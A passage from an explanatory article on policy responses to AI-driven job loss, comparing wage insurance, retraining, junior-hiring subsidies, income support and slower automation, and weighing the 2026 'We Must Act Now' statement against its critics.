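Firms could reduce the cost by paying juniors less in return for guaranteed training, as in many apprenticeships. They could also have juniors check AI's work, or practise on old cases where the right answer is known. Juniors would then learn from work with little commercial value, so someone would still have to pay for their time.

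### Measures that help at different times

Each policy suits a particular stage, and some take years to have any effect:

| Measure | When it helps most | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Support for junior hiring | While firms still need future experts | Pays for some hires that firms would have made anyway |
| Retraining | While growing occupations are within workers' reach | The new job may be next |
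| Wage insurance | When displaced workers can find only worse-paid jobs | Does nothing for people who find no job |
| Slower automation | Shortly before wages would start to fall | Lower growth |
| Investment in physical capital | Before many people move into physical work | Slow to build, and robots may take the jobs |
| Income support | When many people can't find work | Very expensive, and may discourage work |
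| Wider ownership of capital | When labour's share is low, but it has to start much earlier | Slow to build up |

The cost of each job created by subsidizing junior hiring depends on how many extra juniors firms take on. If a subsidy of $10,000 per junior raises hiring from 80 to 100, the government pays for all 100, so each of the 20 extra jobs costs $50,000. That may be a good price for an expert the country will need, but not for one whose work AI will soon do.

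Retraining faces the problem Fan identified. A course that retrains data analysts as market researchers is cheap and easy to fill, but it leaves them exposed to the same technology. Courses in nursing or electrical work offer more protection but take longer, and fewer people can complete them.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. For a worker who goes from $60,000 to $44,000, a scheme covering half the gap would pay $8,000 a year, usually for a limited time. On the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, Marinescu proposes such a scheme for a future in which people lose jobs but can find others. The model is Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers displaced by imports, whose wage insurance reportedly paid for itself. That result may not carry over to AI, because Fan finds that competition from Chinese imports affected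 a wider mix of occupations than AI does, which gave workers more options for moving to other work.

In case the jobs don't come back, Marinescu suggests a "Digital Dividend", a cash payment to most people funded by a small tax on the digital sector. One of the podcast's hosts objects that the country can't afford a universal income. Paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the economy and far more than a small tax could raise. A payment of $100 a month would cost a tenth as much but wouldn't replace anyone's wage. Governments could more easily afford the payments if automation had doubled output and they could tax the owners of the machines.

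Wider ownership of capital would give people an income directly from those machines. At a return of 5 percent, someone needs $500,000 in shares to receive $25,000 a year. Most workers can't save that much quickly, least of all after losing a job. A public fund could buy shares for them, but it would need many years of contributions or heavy borrowing before it paid out much.

Kording and Marinescu propose slowing automation and using the time to invest in physical capital. Marinescu told Penn Today that people moving into in-person work will need buildings, such as coffee shops and restaurants. More space and equipment would make each worker more productive and help keep wages up as the number of workers grows. The researchers accept that slower automation means less growth, but argue that the loss is smaller if extra intelligence adds little to output.

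Slowing automation too soon would delay a pay rise, because wages rise before they fall in their baseline model. They also suggest taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services while automation is under way. This would protect teachers and shop staff but raise prices for people who rely on cheap online services, including those who live far from a doctor. Althoff and Reichardt, by contrast, want to make AI easier to adopt, because average wages in their model hardly rise when learning to use it is hard. Each proposal can make sense at a different stage of automation, but either could lower wages if a government misjudges the stage.

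### Acting early or waiting

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for action on AI before the evidence is complete. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and lists large-scale job losses among the risks. It calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI towards complementing people.

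The statement proposes no specific policies. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the organisers won broad agreement by keeping the text short and vague. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that the signatories include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, Dave Karpf argues that such letters help the AI industry by keeping people talking about how fast AI is changing. Even if they do, the warning could still be correct.

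Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists in which eight expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth.

The economist Noah Smith refused to sign. In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he argues that nobody can steer AI towards helping workers, because inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions. He gives the example of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted that human radiologists would be gone within a few years. Their hiring and pay boomed instead. Smith also notes that employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT. He concludes that doing nothing may be best.

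His point about radiologists shows that acting on a wrong forecast can do harm. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists when Hinton made his prediction, patients would now be waiting longer for scans. Students also lose out if they avoid a profession that survives, and a country loses out if it slows down a technology that would have raised wages.

The steady employment figures are a weaker reason to wait, because they are consistent both with AI helping workers permanently and with AI helping them before it replaces them. Kording warns against complacency for this reason. The measures that take the longest, such as training experts and building up capital, also have to start while employment still looks good.

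A simple calculation shows when acting early makes sense. Suppose early measures cost $20 billion whether or not mass displacement comes, and prevent $100 billion of losses if it does. A government that waits spends the $20 billion only if displacement comes, but by then it can prevent only $40 billion of losses. If the probability of displacement is p, the expected gains in billions are:

- acting early: 100p − 20
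- waiting: (40 − 20)p = 20p

Acting early is better if p is above 25 percent. At 50 percent, acting early gains $30 billion on average, compared with $10 billion for waiting. At 10 percent, it loses $10 billion, while waiting gains $2 billion. The figures are invented, but they show that a government can have good reason to prepare for something it thinks probably won't happen. The better choice also depends on how much the government could still help if it waited.

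In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's, opposes new controls on AI before anyone knows what harm it will do. He wants governments and companies to build the ability to respond quickly instead. A reader replied that a quick response is unlikely, because Congress still hasn't dealt with the harm social media does to children after well over a decade.

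Some measures avoid much of this dispute because they cost little if the forecast is wrong. Congress could pass a wage-insurance law now, and it would pay out very little unless displaced workers took lower-paid jobs. Congress could also make income support rise automatically if long-term unemployment passes a set level. Support for junior hiring can't work this way, because ten years or more may pass before a shortage of experts shows up in the data.
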